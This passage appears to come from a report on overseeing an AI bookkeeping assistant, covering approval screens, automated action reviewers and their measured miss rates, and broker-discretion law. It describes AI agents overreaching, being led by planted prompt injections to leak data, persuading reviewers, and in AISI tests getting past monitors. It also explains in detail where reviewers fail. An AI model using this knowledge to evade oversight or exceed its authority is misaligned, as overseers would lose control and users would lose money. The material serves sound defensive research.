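Approval requests could show an action's effects instead of the command. Of the 105 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to users' approval habits, 80 involved users who had let the agent run without asking for approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

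Researchers have tested this proposal directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

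Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four designs, made 960 decisions about requests of this sort. Half the requests were harmful:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
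| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change, adding a sentence that stated the consequence, reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The sentence didn't help when the harm depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence.

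The better screens still cost little. The last one took 17 seconds longer than the first, or about 19 cents of the owner's time, and raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%, though people also refused a few more legitimate requests. The analysis was exploratory, and both catch rates would probably be lower if only one request in 100 were harmful. Hossain and colleagues also gave participants correct statements of the consequences. In practice, software would have to find those consequences, and in a separate test it detected 89% of violations. A reviewer might trust the screen just as much when the software missed one.

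A good approval request from a bookkeeping assistant would read, "This sends $9,900 to an account the firm has never paid. The supplier's last 12 invoices listed a different account." The owner could judge this request much faster than a payment order and a scanned invoice.

The assistant could also present its work for approval in batches. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. Each check takes time, but waiting longer between checks leaves the user more steps to search for an error and the agent more work to redo. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so steps 4 and 5 share a check.

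In a test with 48 people, this schedule took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. The test didn't compare batches with approving every action. The model also accounts only for time, and the user checks work that the agent has already done. Checking afterwards is fine for sorting invoices, but it's too late to stop a payment to a thief. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

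Reviewing payments in batches before they go out would suit the firm better. The owner could see two identical invoices side by side and compare the batch's total with what the firm needs for wages. This approach resembles the batch review that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but none of these experiments tested it.

Watching the assistant and interrupting it is common in practice, but none of these studies compared it with approval in advance. Interrupting works only if the person has enough time to react. Summer Yue watched OpenClaw delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. A payment can go out in less than a second, so the owner would need a delay before the money leaves and a stop button that doesn't depend on the model.

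Finally, the firm could measure how often its reviewer catches errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people notice them. They caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, though that matters less to an owner who chooses to be tested. The false invoices that test the assistant could also test the owner. If the bookkeeping software added two a month to the 30 that the owner reviews, the owner would have 24 results after a year. Catching 17 would fit the 70% assumed in the placement test. If the owner caught only four, reading invoices wouldn't be working, and the owner should phone suppliers on a known number before approving large payments.

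## Approval by an automated reviewer

An owner who catches only four of 24 planted invoices could instead have a second model allow or block each of the assistant's actions. An automated reviewer like this doesn't get tired. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made the default on most plans in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the current version start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

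### The order of checks

Auto mode takes each action through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles it:

1. The user's own allow, deny and ask rules come first. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let Claude run any program, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the reviewer.
2. Claude can read files and edit most files inside the project freely. Version control normally lets the user undo these edits.
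3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning it through before deciding.
5. If the model still objects, Claude receives the reason and has to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user approves actions by hand.

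The last step assumes that a user is present. In Anthropic's March version, a session that reached the limit ended if nobody was there to ask. In the current version, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working. A bookkeeping assistant that starts work when an invoice arrives at night would need a way to leave the user a question for the morning.

The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block by default, including destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and switching off safety checks. Customers can add to the list, make exceptions and specify which outside systems to trust. In August, Anthropic added a category of "hard denies", which are actions the reviewer should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outsider.

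### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the assistant's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations because the assistant could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision. For example, the assistant might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and the reviewer might believe it.

Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls from the reviewer's input, since attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious text. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic gave it the explanations and results. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

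Under this design, a reviewer at the firm could check whether the owner's instructions allowed a $2,400 payment, but it couldn't tell whether the invoice was forged, because it would never read the invoice. Claude Code lets developers attach their own notes to a tool's results for the reviewer to read. Bookkeeping software could use similar notes to report that an account isn't on the verified list, or that the supplier usually charges $900.

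When Claude passes work to another agent, that agent receives Claude's instructions as though a user had written them, so anything Claude asks for looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before Claude hands it over, while it is still clear that the idea was Claude's. The reviewer also checks the second agent's work at the end, in case the agent was misled by something it read.

### Error rates in March 2026

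Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The reasoning stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more harmful actions. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only about nine misses. Wilson's formula gives a 95% range for a proportion p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96:

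(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The true rate could also be higher because the set includes only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

What these rates mean in practice depends on how many actions are harmful, which Anthropic's tests don't measure. For 10,000 actions, three assumed rates give these results:

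| Harmful actions | Missed, with 95% range | Ordinary actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.0) | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 (9 to 30) | 40 | 68% |

If ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, about five in six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable because Claude usually only has to try again after a mistaken block. The fast filter alone would have blocked about 850 ordinary actions, so the second stage prevents roughly 810 mistaken blocks but lets through about one more harmful action.

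### Mistaking something else for consent

A bookkeeping reviewer could also wrongly conclude that the owner has consented to a payment, the most common kind of mistake behind the misses that Anthropic examined. Suppose the owner approves a $12,000 payment to a builder in May, and in June tells the assistant to "sort out the builder". If the assistant then orders a $14,000 payment, the May approval and the June instruction both look like permission, but the owner hasn't approved this payment.

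In March, Anthropic had tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to prevent this error but found no change that did more good than harm. According to Anthropic's current documentation, to clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that one action. To approve the builder's payment, the user could say "pay Hill Builders' June invoice for $14,000", but "you can make large payments" would be too general.

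Prohibitions are meant to last longer. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude concludes that the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the restriction by reading the conversation, so compaction can remove it, just as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

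### Harm in real sessions

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data analysis. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and used a second scale to rate how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting records from a live database.

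Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level.

Users chose their own mode, which could explain part of the difference, because some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer who uses auto mode every day but checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the two methods are equally good at preventing it.

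Anthropic also reports the share of flagged sessions that contained harm, but not how often it flagged each kind of session. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions produce 100 flags, and 10,000 auto mode sessions produce 300 because blocked attempts look alarming. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall.

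The grader is also a model, and if it misreads consent in the same way as the reviewer, it will count some unauthorised actions as requested. This would favour auto mode, because its reviewer tends to let those actions through. Anthropic's commercial interest is a concern here, as it was in its experiment on paid testers. The 2.4% and 6.3% figures are therefore weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents, though none of this shows that auto mode is worse than manual approval.

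A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was better controlled. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

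Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which suggests that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic hadn't prepared for. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, its programming agent, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff use it. Codex works in a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720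 requests.

The two companies chose differently about what their reviewers should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation, says that its reviewer usually receives the assistant's visible updates and the tools' results, though not its hidden reasoning:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading files and most edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox already allows |
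| Assistant's explanations | Removed | Visible updates included |
| Results of tool calls | Removed | Relevant results included |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Overreach missed in the developer's test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

OpenAI's reviewer has more evidence about whether an action makes sense, but it also reads more text that could mislead it. The last row doesn't show which design is better, because each company used its own cases and OpenAI's were synthetic.

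Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with auto mode off, so nearly all of that protection came from the models rather than from auto mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

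For owners who find that too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's documentation recommends adding narrow permissions for the safe ones instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. At the firm, the monthly rent payment to the verified landlord could have its own rule, with a fixed amount and date.

### Independent tests

The first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on unclear instructions. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to carry out tasks in operating software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something.

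Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far (95% interval 74% to 87%), partly because 37% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which skip review by design. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They also tested the early April version, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's rules and underlying model. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account of where the reviewer fails.

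A newer test, published in September, found that auto mode seldom blocks necessary actions but leaves a lot of unnecessary access open. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In one, the user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. At each stage, the researchers also proposed other calls, such as changing the amount to 0.01 or redirecting a different payment to an attacker. Auto mode correctly allowed the new rent and refused the wrong amounts it was given.

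They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, so that an irreversible transfer counted 27 times as much as a harmless read. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions in every system, the results were:

| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Attacks whose calls were all allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 30% | 1–3% | 13% |
| Progent | 10% | 13% | 6% |
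| CaMeL | 9% | 32% | 3% |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Permission Assistant is a research system in which a model predicts whether the user would permit each call. The comparison is a little unfair to auto mode, which aims to stop serious harm and has no reason to block every unnecessary call. Auto mode also judged the proposed calls without the history of a normal session. But a bookkeeping assistant should be able to pay only the bills it needs to pay, so the stricter standard is right for the firm. Progent and CaMeL come closer to meeting that standard because they work out permissions for each task.

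Reviewers can do much better when the evidence about permission is clear. Jing, Chen and colleagues (*Same Operation, Different Permission*, 2026) tested this in October by presenting the same action with valid and invalid permission. A refund, for example, is authorised while a delegation is active and unauthorised after someone revokes it. Two of the eight reviewers got all 160 cases right. Another, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 unauthorised actions, because nothing about a refund looks harmful.

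These scenarios specified who had authorised what, whereas AmPermBench left the authorisation vague. The two studies used different reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a clearer mandate could help the firm at least as much as a better reviewer.

Jing and colleagues also found that adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. On 1,215 questions taken from real access-control examples, the best model wrongly approved one request. A second reviewer stopped that one but also refused 171 legitimate requests. In another setup, one model gave unusable answers to about three quarters of the cases. The software blocked all of these, which made the reviewer look strict when it had failed. The firm should therefore test a reviewer by counting the good payments it allows as well as the bad ones it stops.

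### Shared blind spots and unclear responsibility

The owner's misses may be correlated with the reviewer's, as they can be with the assistant's. Suppose the owner misses 30% of bad payments, the reviewer misses 17%, and one bad $15,000 invoice arrives each month. The average monthly loss is $765 if their misses are independent, but $2,550 if the owner misses everything the reviewer misses.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives some evidence that people and the reviewer tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, presumably because some of the commands looked harmless to both.

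The assistant and the reviewer may have even more in common, since the same company usually trains both. The owner can also pass a mistake on to the reviewer. Auto mode allowed every call that Sharma and colleagues put in the user's own message, so the reviewer may not stop an owner who believes a forged invoice and orders its payment.

OpenAI replies that the two models have different jobs. The assistant is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. Anthropic also gives its reviewer different information, so an argument that has misled the assistant doesn't reach the reviewer directly. Both differences are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors, but neither removes errors that come from similar training. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026)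 notes that AI companies often build the monitors for their internal agents from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies to test whether those monitors can be trusted.

Automated review also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. With manual approval, a particular person approved the action, whereas in auto mode the developer wrote the default rules, an administrator may have changed them, and a model allowed the action. The developers say the user remains in charge. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer who told Vorwerck that he checks such work by hand said, "you're still responsible for what happens."

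That answer is reasonable for an engineer who chose auto mode and knows when to leave it, but it works less well for someone who gets it by default and may not know which actions are high-stakes. The firm can avoid some of the confusion by stating in the mandate that the owner is responsible for payments, and by recording which rule, reviewer or person allowed each one. It can also leave some decisions to a person regardless of the reviewer's assessment. For example, a manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails and messages to other people.

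OpenAI warns that its reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. This limit is more important given research published in December on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

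Auto mode's reviewer is less exposed to that change, because it never reads the assistant's reasoning. But AISI also found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions in a test, so this doesn't show that a bookkeeping assistant would try to evade its reviewer, but a catch rate measured with one assistant may not hold for its successor. The firm should repeat its test with planted invoices whenever the software supplier replaces either model, and keep the limits on the payment server whatever the result.

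## What the law adds when a broker gains discretion

American courts and regulators have spent decades on a similar handover, in which an investor lets a stockbroker trade without asking first. The resulting rules are among the most developed for an adviser who gains the authority to act. In a non-discretionary account, the broker recommends trades and the customer decides on each one, while the broker of a discretionary account may choose and make the trades.

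### Duties that end with the trade

Sheldon Leib, an accountant, opened an account at Merrill Lynch in December 1971 with $30,000 he had inherited. His broker, John Kulhavi, suggested shares from the firm's research lists, and the two talked by phone, usually four or five times a day. Leib approved every trade. The account made modest profits for about six months and then lost nearly everything. Leib sued, arguing that Kulhavi should have told him that such heavy trading couldn't be profitable.

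In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978), a federal district court in Michigan had to decide what a broker owes a customer. Leib compared a broker's duties to those a lawyer owes a client, while Merrill Lynch said they cover a single transaction at a time. Judge Feikens found that the duties depend on who chooses the trades.

In a non-discretionary account, the broker must study a share before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest in the sale and state the important facts truthfully. The broker also needs the customer's permission before trading, and must then carry out the order promptly. These duties end when the trade is complete, so the broker has no legal duty to pass on bad news about the company that arrives a week later.

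A broker with discretion doesn't need permission for each trade but takes on duties that continue between trades. The broker has to keep the account in line with the customer's objectives, follow the market and respond to changes that affect the customer, report each completed trade, and explain the risks and practical effects of the overall approach.

A bookkeeping assistant that only advises can likewise treat each invoice as a separate question. Once it is authorized to pay bills for months at a time, it also needs to notice if the firm's largest customer has stopped paying and there may not be enough money for wages.

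Leib lost. Kulhavi had picked nearly all the shares, but Leib understood the market, discussed each purchase and made the final decision himself. The judge held that Leib was therefore responsible for the pattern of trading, even if it was excessive, and that the broker's commissions made no difference. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1981, and another appeals court later called it "seminal".

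### When the customer approves everything

When a customer opens a non-discretionary account but the broker makes the decisions, courts hold the broker to the same continuing duties as if the customer had granted discretion from the start. Judge Feikens cited *Hecht v. Harris* (1970), in which a 77-year-old widow received a slip for each trade and a monthly statement, and spoke to her broker several times a week. The court still found that the broker had taken control of her account, and held him liable for trading excessively without explaining the dangers.

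To decide who controls an account, courts consider the customer's age, education and experience, and whether the broker is also a friend. They also consider whether the broker traded without the customer's approval and how often the two discussed the account. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has a shorter test. According to its *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018), a broker has control in fact if the customer routinely follows the broker's advice because the customer can't evaluate it and exercise independent judgment.

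Under either test, an owner who approves all 400 of the assistant's recommendations hasn't necessarily given up control. Leib approved nearly everything too. An owner who could spot a bad invoice but only skims the list is in much the same legal position as Leib and would probably bear the loss. An owner who approves foreign tax payments without understanding them is more like the widow.

The owner's catch rate could be 10% in both cases, though, and the firm would lose the same amount. Courts decide who should bear a loss, and they can fairly hold a capable customer to a careless "yes". But a safeguard designer needs to know whether anybody is checking, because if nobody is, the assistant needs the same spending limits and reviews as one that acts, however capable the owner is.

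The Second Circuit clarified the limit on a broker's duties in *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002). Henryk de Kwiatkowski, a wealthy aircraft dealer, bet on the US dollar through a non-discretionary account at the brokerage Bear Stearns. His position peaked at $6.5 billion. He spoke to his broker often, sometimes several times a day, and had access to the firm's senior economists. Between October 1994 and March 1995 he lost $215 million.

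He argued that a firm that had given him so much advice should also have warned him when the outlook changed. In February 1995, for example, two of its employees published a negative forecast for the dollar, which he said he never received. A jury found Bear Stearns negligent, and with interest he stood to receive $164.5 million.

The appeals court reversed the judgment. It held that giving advice, even frequently, doesn't oblige a broker to keep giving it. Otherwise a customer could recover losses by pointing to any fact that, in hindsight, would have changed the decision. Brokers must still take reasonable care over the advice they do give. They owe more to customers who depend on them because of impaired faculties, an unusually close relationship, or so little understanding that the broker is effectively in control. De Kwiatkowski was an experienced speculator and fitted none of these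 descriptions.

Rosen (2002), in *The Kwiatkowski Decision*, argues that the ruling applies equally to small, inexperienced investors unless the broker has effectively taken over the account. Rosen had written a brief for the securities industry in support of Bear Stearns. He suggests that brokers add a clause to their contracts saying that giving advice does not oblige them to update it.

An owner shouldn't assume that an advice-only assistant will update its advice either. Suppose that on Monday it recommends paying an invoice, and on Wednesday the supplier emails to say that criminals have been sending false bills in its name. The assistant may not connect the email to its earlier advice unless someone has set it up to recheck unpaid invoices. One reason courts give for limiting brokers' duties is that no broker could tell every customer every relevant fact. That reason is weaker for software,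 which can easily recheck 400 invoices, although an owner who receives a warning about each one will soon stop reading them.

Regulators have since become less willing to excuse brokers who only recommend. In 2018, FINRA proposed dropping the control test from its rule against excessive trading. To prove control, customers in effect had to admit that they couldn't judge the advice, and FINRA worried that the test gave unscrupulous brokers a defence. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left the test out of its new rule on recommendations, and both changes took effect in June 2020. A broker now needs a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommendations, taken together, isn't excessive, even if the customer approves each one. Leib's complaint would have a better chance with a regulator today. An advice-only assistant could also recommend 50 purchases that are each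 sensible but that the firm can't afford together, so testers should check the total as well as each recommendation.

### Written authority, supervision and review

Customers can give a broker discretion only under certain conditions. Parts (a) to (c) of FINRA's Rule 3260, *Discretionary Accounts*, set them out, and most have a plausible counterpart in bookkeeping:

| Part | What the rule requires | Counterpart for the bookkeeping assistant |
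|---|---|---|
| (a) | Trades are not excessive in size or frequency, given the customer's resources and the character of the account | Total payments fit the firm's income and usual spending |
| (b) | The customer authorises one or more stated individuals, in writing and in advance | The owner writes a mandate for this assistant, which has its own login |
| (b) | The brokerage firm accepts the account in writing | A named person agrees in writing to supervise the assistant |
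| (c) | A supervisor promptly approves each discretionary order in writing | The firm's accountant signs off each day's payments |
| (c) | A supervisor frequently reviews the account for excessive trading | The accountant compares the month's totals with earlier months |

The rule doesn't cover a broker who chooses only the time or price of a trade after the customer has fixed the security and the amount. By default, that freedom lasts only until the end of the day. Similarly, choosing which day to pay an approved invoice is a much smaller power than choosing which invoices to pay.

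A supervisor at the brokerage firm gives the approval in part (c). The customer has already agreed not to approve each trade, so the rule requires someone else to check the broker's work. This approval can come after the trade. In *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015), which proposed a new version of the rule, FINRA said supervisors could approve trades afterwards and in bulk if they did so promptly. The new version would also have made explicit that brokers can't supervise their own discretionary trades.

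Approving payments after they are made can't stop the first payment to a thief, though it can stop the second. Careful approval also takes the accountant as long as checking the same payments beforehand. Reviewing the whole account takes less time and can reveal problems that wouldn't show up in any single payment.

The brokerage firm's acceptance is the hardest part to copy for an AI assistant. When a customer grants discretion, a company with trained supervisors formally takes on the account. An owner who connects an assistant to the bank may have nobody in that role unless the software supplier agrees to fill it or the owner appoints someone.

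### Churning, which shows only in the total

Brokers who earn a commission on each trade have a reason to trade too much. A broker who controls a customer's account and trades excessively for personal gain is churning. Each purchase may suit the customer on its own, and the paperwork may be in order, so the abuse becomes visible only when someone adds up the trades.

FINRA describes two measures for doing this, which are usually worked out for a year:

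turnover rate = total purchases ÷ average amount invested

cost-to-equity ratio = commissions and other costs ÷ average equity

Equity is the value of the account minus any loans. The second ratio is the return the customer would need just to cover the costs.

Suppose a retired teacher has an average of $50,000 invested and no loans. Once a month the broker sells $30,000 of shares and buys $30,000 of others, charging 1.5%, or $450, on each sale and each purchase. After a year:

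turnover rate = 12 × $30,000 ÷ $50,000 = 7.2

cost-to-equity ratio = 24 × $450 ÷ $50,000 = 21.6%

According to FINRA's notice, a turnover rate of six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading. The teacher's account exceeds both levels, though a $450 commission on a $30,000 trade might not have seemed alarming.

These levels are warning signs, and the customer's circumstances can raise or lower them considerably. For cautious customers, a turnover rate as low as 2.1 has supported a finding of excessive trading, as has a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7%. In another case, a turnover rate of 9.6 wasn't excessive, because the customers had highly speculative goals and could afford the losses. So even if the teacher's broker cut the trading by two thirds, it could still be excessive.

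Leib bought $298,507 of securities with his $30,000, which the court calculated as a turnover of 9.95, or roughly 7.5 a year over about 16 months. He paid about $10,100 in commissions and interest, or about 25% of his original investment per year. Both figures are above FINRA's warning levels, but this didn't help Leib once the court had found that he controlled the account.

### An account-level check for the assistant

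A bookkeeping assistant earns no commission, but it can also make payments that look fine individually and add up to a problem. Suppose a cleaning company that has always billed the firm $900 a month starts sending a $900 invoice every week, and the assistant pays them all. The company is on the verified list, the daily total is well under the cap, and no invoice triggers the mandate's rule about bills more than twice the usual amount. Over a year, the firm would pay $46,800 instead of $10,800.

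Suppose also that the assistant learned in training to value paying on time, and it begins to send every payment by same-day transfer. This costs $25 each time instead of $1. No single fee would bother the owner, but a monthly comparison would show both problems:

| Measure | Usual month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid without approval | $300,000 | $302,700 |
| Paid to the cleaning company | $900 | $3,600 |
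| Transfer fees | $380 | $9,575 |
| Fees as a share of the money paid | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The total has risen by less than 1%, so checking it alone would miss the extra invoices. The review needs to break payments down by supplier and count costs separately, much as FINRA uses one ratio for the volume of trading and another for its cost.

No regulator has published warning levels for an assistant that pays bills, so the owner would have to derive them from the firm's own records. The owner could reasonably start by flagging any supplier whose monthly total is more than double its average for the past year, and any month in which fees exceed 0.5% of payments. Some flags will be false alarms, such as those for heating bills in January. Ordinary software should calculate the figures from the bank's records, because an assistant that has misunderstood its job may also misreport the results.

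### Does the incentive matter?

A broker who doesn't earn commissions may need less supervision if commissions are what cause churning. In 2015, FINRA proposed exempting accounts charged only a flat fee or a percentage of their assets from the restrictions on excessive trading and the requirement to approve individual trades. It reasoned that the concerns about excessive trading don't apply to these accounts. But anyone placing orders for such a customer would still have needed written authority and would have had to stay within it.

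The exemption never took effect. In 2019, FINRA moved the old rule into its current rulebook as Rule 3260 "without any substantive changes", according to the Federal Register's notice of the filing (2019). FINRA said it would keep reviewing the rules it had moved and expected to propose substantive changes to some or all of them. Rule 3260 still has no exception for fee-based accounts.

The proposal separated how closely a broker's trades should be reviewed from whether the broker needs the customer's permission, a distinction that is also useful for AI assistants. A broker who earns no commission has less reason to overtrade, which is a reason for lighter review, but still needs permission. By the same logic, an owner should prefer software with a flat monthly price to software that charges for each payment, because a supplier that charges per payment earns more when its assistant pays more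 often.

But removing the supplier's incentive wouldn't make the review unnecessary. The assistant that overspent on same-day transfers had no financial motive. It had learned the wrong priority, and an attacker's instructions or a software fault could have caused the same fees.

### Who answers for an AI agent

FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report for 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Greg Ruppert, a FINRA executive, has since written in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA staff found brokerage firms moving from discussing agents to early practical use. The types they are exploring include agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

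Ruppert warns that agents may act without human approval, or beyond the authority the user gave or meant to give. Their many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. He also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, so something like churning could occur without a commission.

These observations don't create new rules or reinterpret old ones. FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, and they continue to apply when a firm uses AI. It's unclear, though, how Rule 3260 would apply to an AI agent. The rule requires written authority for a "stated individual", which most naturally means a person. If so, a customer would have to authorise a named broker, who would then use the agent as a tool. A supervisor would also have to approve each of the agent's discretionary orders promptly, and an agent might place thousands in a day.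 Bulk approval could formally meet that requirement, but the supervisor probably wouldn't notice many problems with individual orders.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed the subject in November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. In both countries, it is fairly settled that a regulated financial firm can't avoid its duties to the regulator by saying that an AI agent made the decision.

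The law is less settled on who bears the loss when an agent does something its user never authorised, and the rules for brokers don't apply to an ordinary firm paying its bills. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant emails a supplier and agrees to a 10% price rise, which its mandate doesn't allow. A firm could be bound by a human employee who did this, if the firm's own conduct had given the supplier good reason to believe the employee had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, which also suggests that the owner would be liable to the supplier. But a court might decide differently if the supplier knew it was dealing with an AI and had reason to doubt its authority.

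Whether the owner could recover the money from the software company would depend heavily on their contract. De Kwiatkowski had signed agreements that made him solely responsible for his investments, which counted against him. Rosen notes that the court also refused to treat Bear Stearns's stricter internal policies as legal duties, because that would discourage companies from adopting such policies. If courts took the same view of AI companies, an owner couldn't win a claim merely by showing that a model had broken its developer's published rules. Before connecting the bank account, the owner should check whether the contract specifies who pays if the assistant sends $14,000 despite a $10,000 limit.

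## When consent must be renewed

The bookkeeping assistant's mandate runs until 31 March 2027. Before then, the software supplier may switch to a new model, the firm may start buying from abroad, or the owner may fall ill. A user renews consent by deciding again that existing authority should continue or should cover a new case. Investment and agency law tie many of these decisions to particular events, so they don't depend on an agent noticing that it should ask.

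### Authority that runs out with the day

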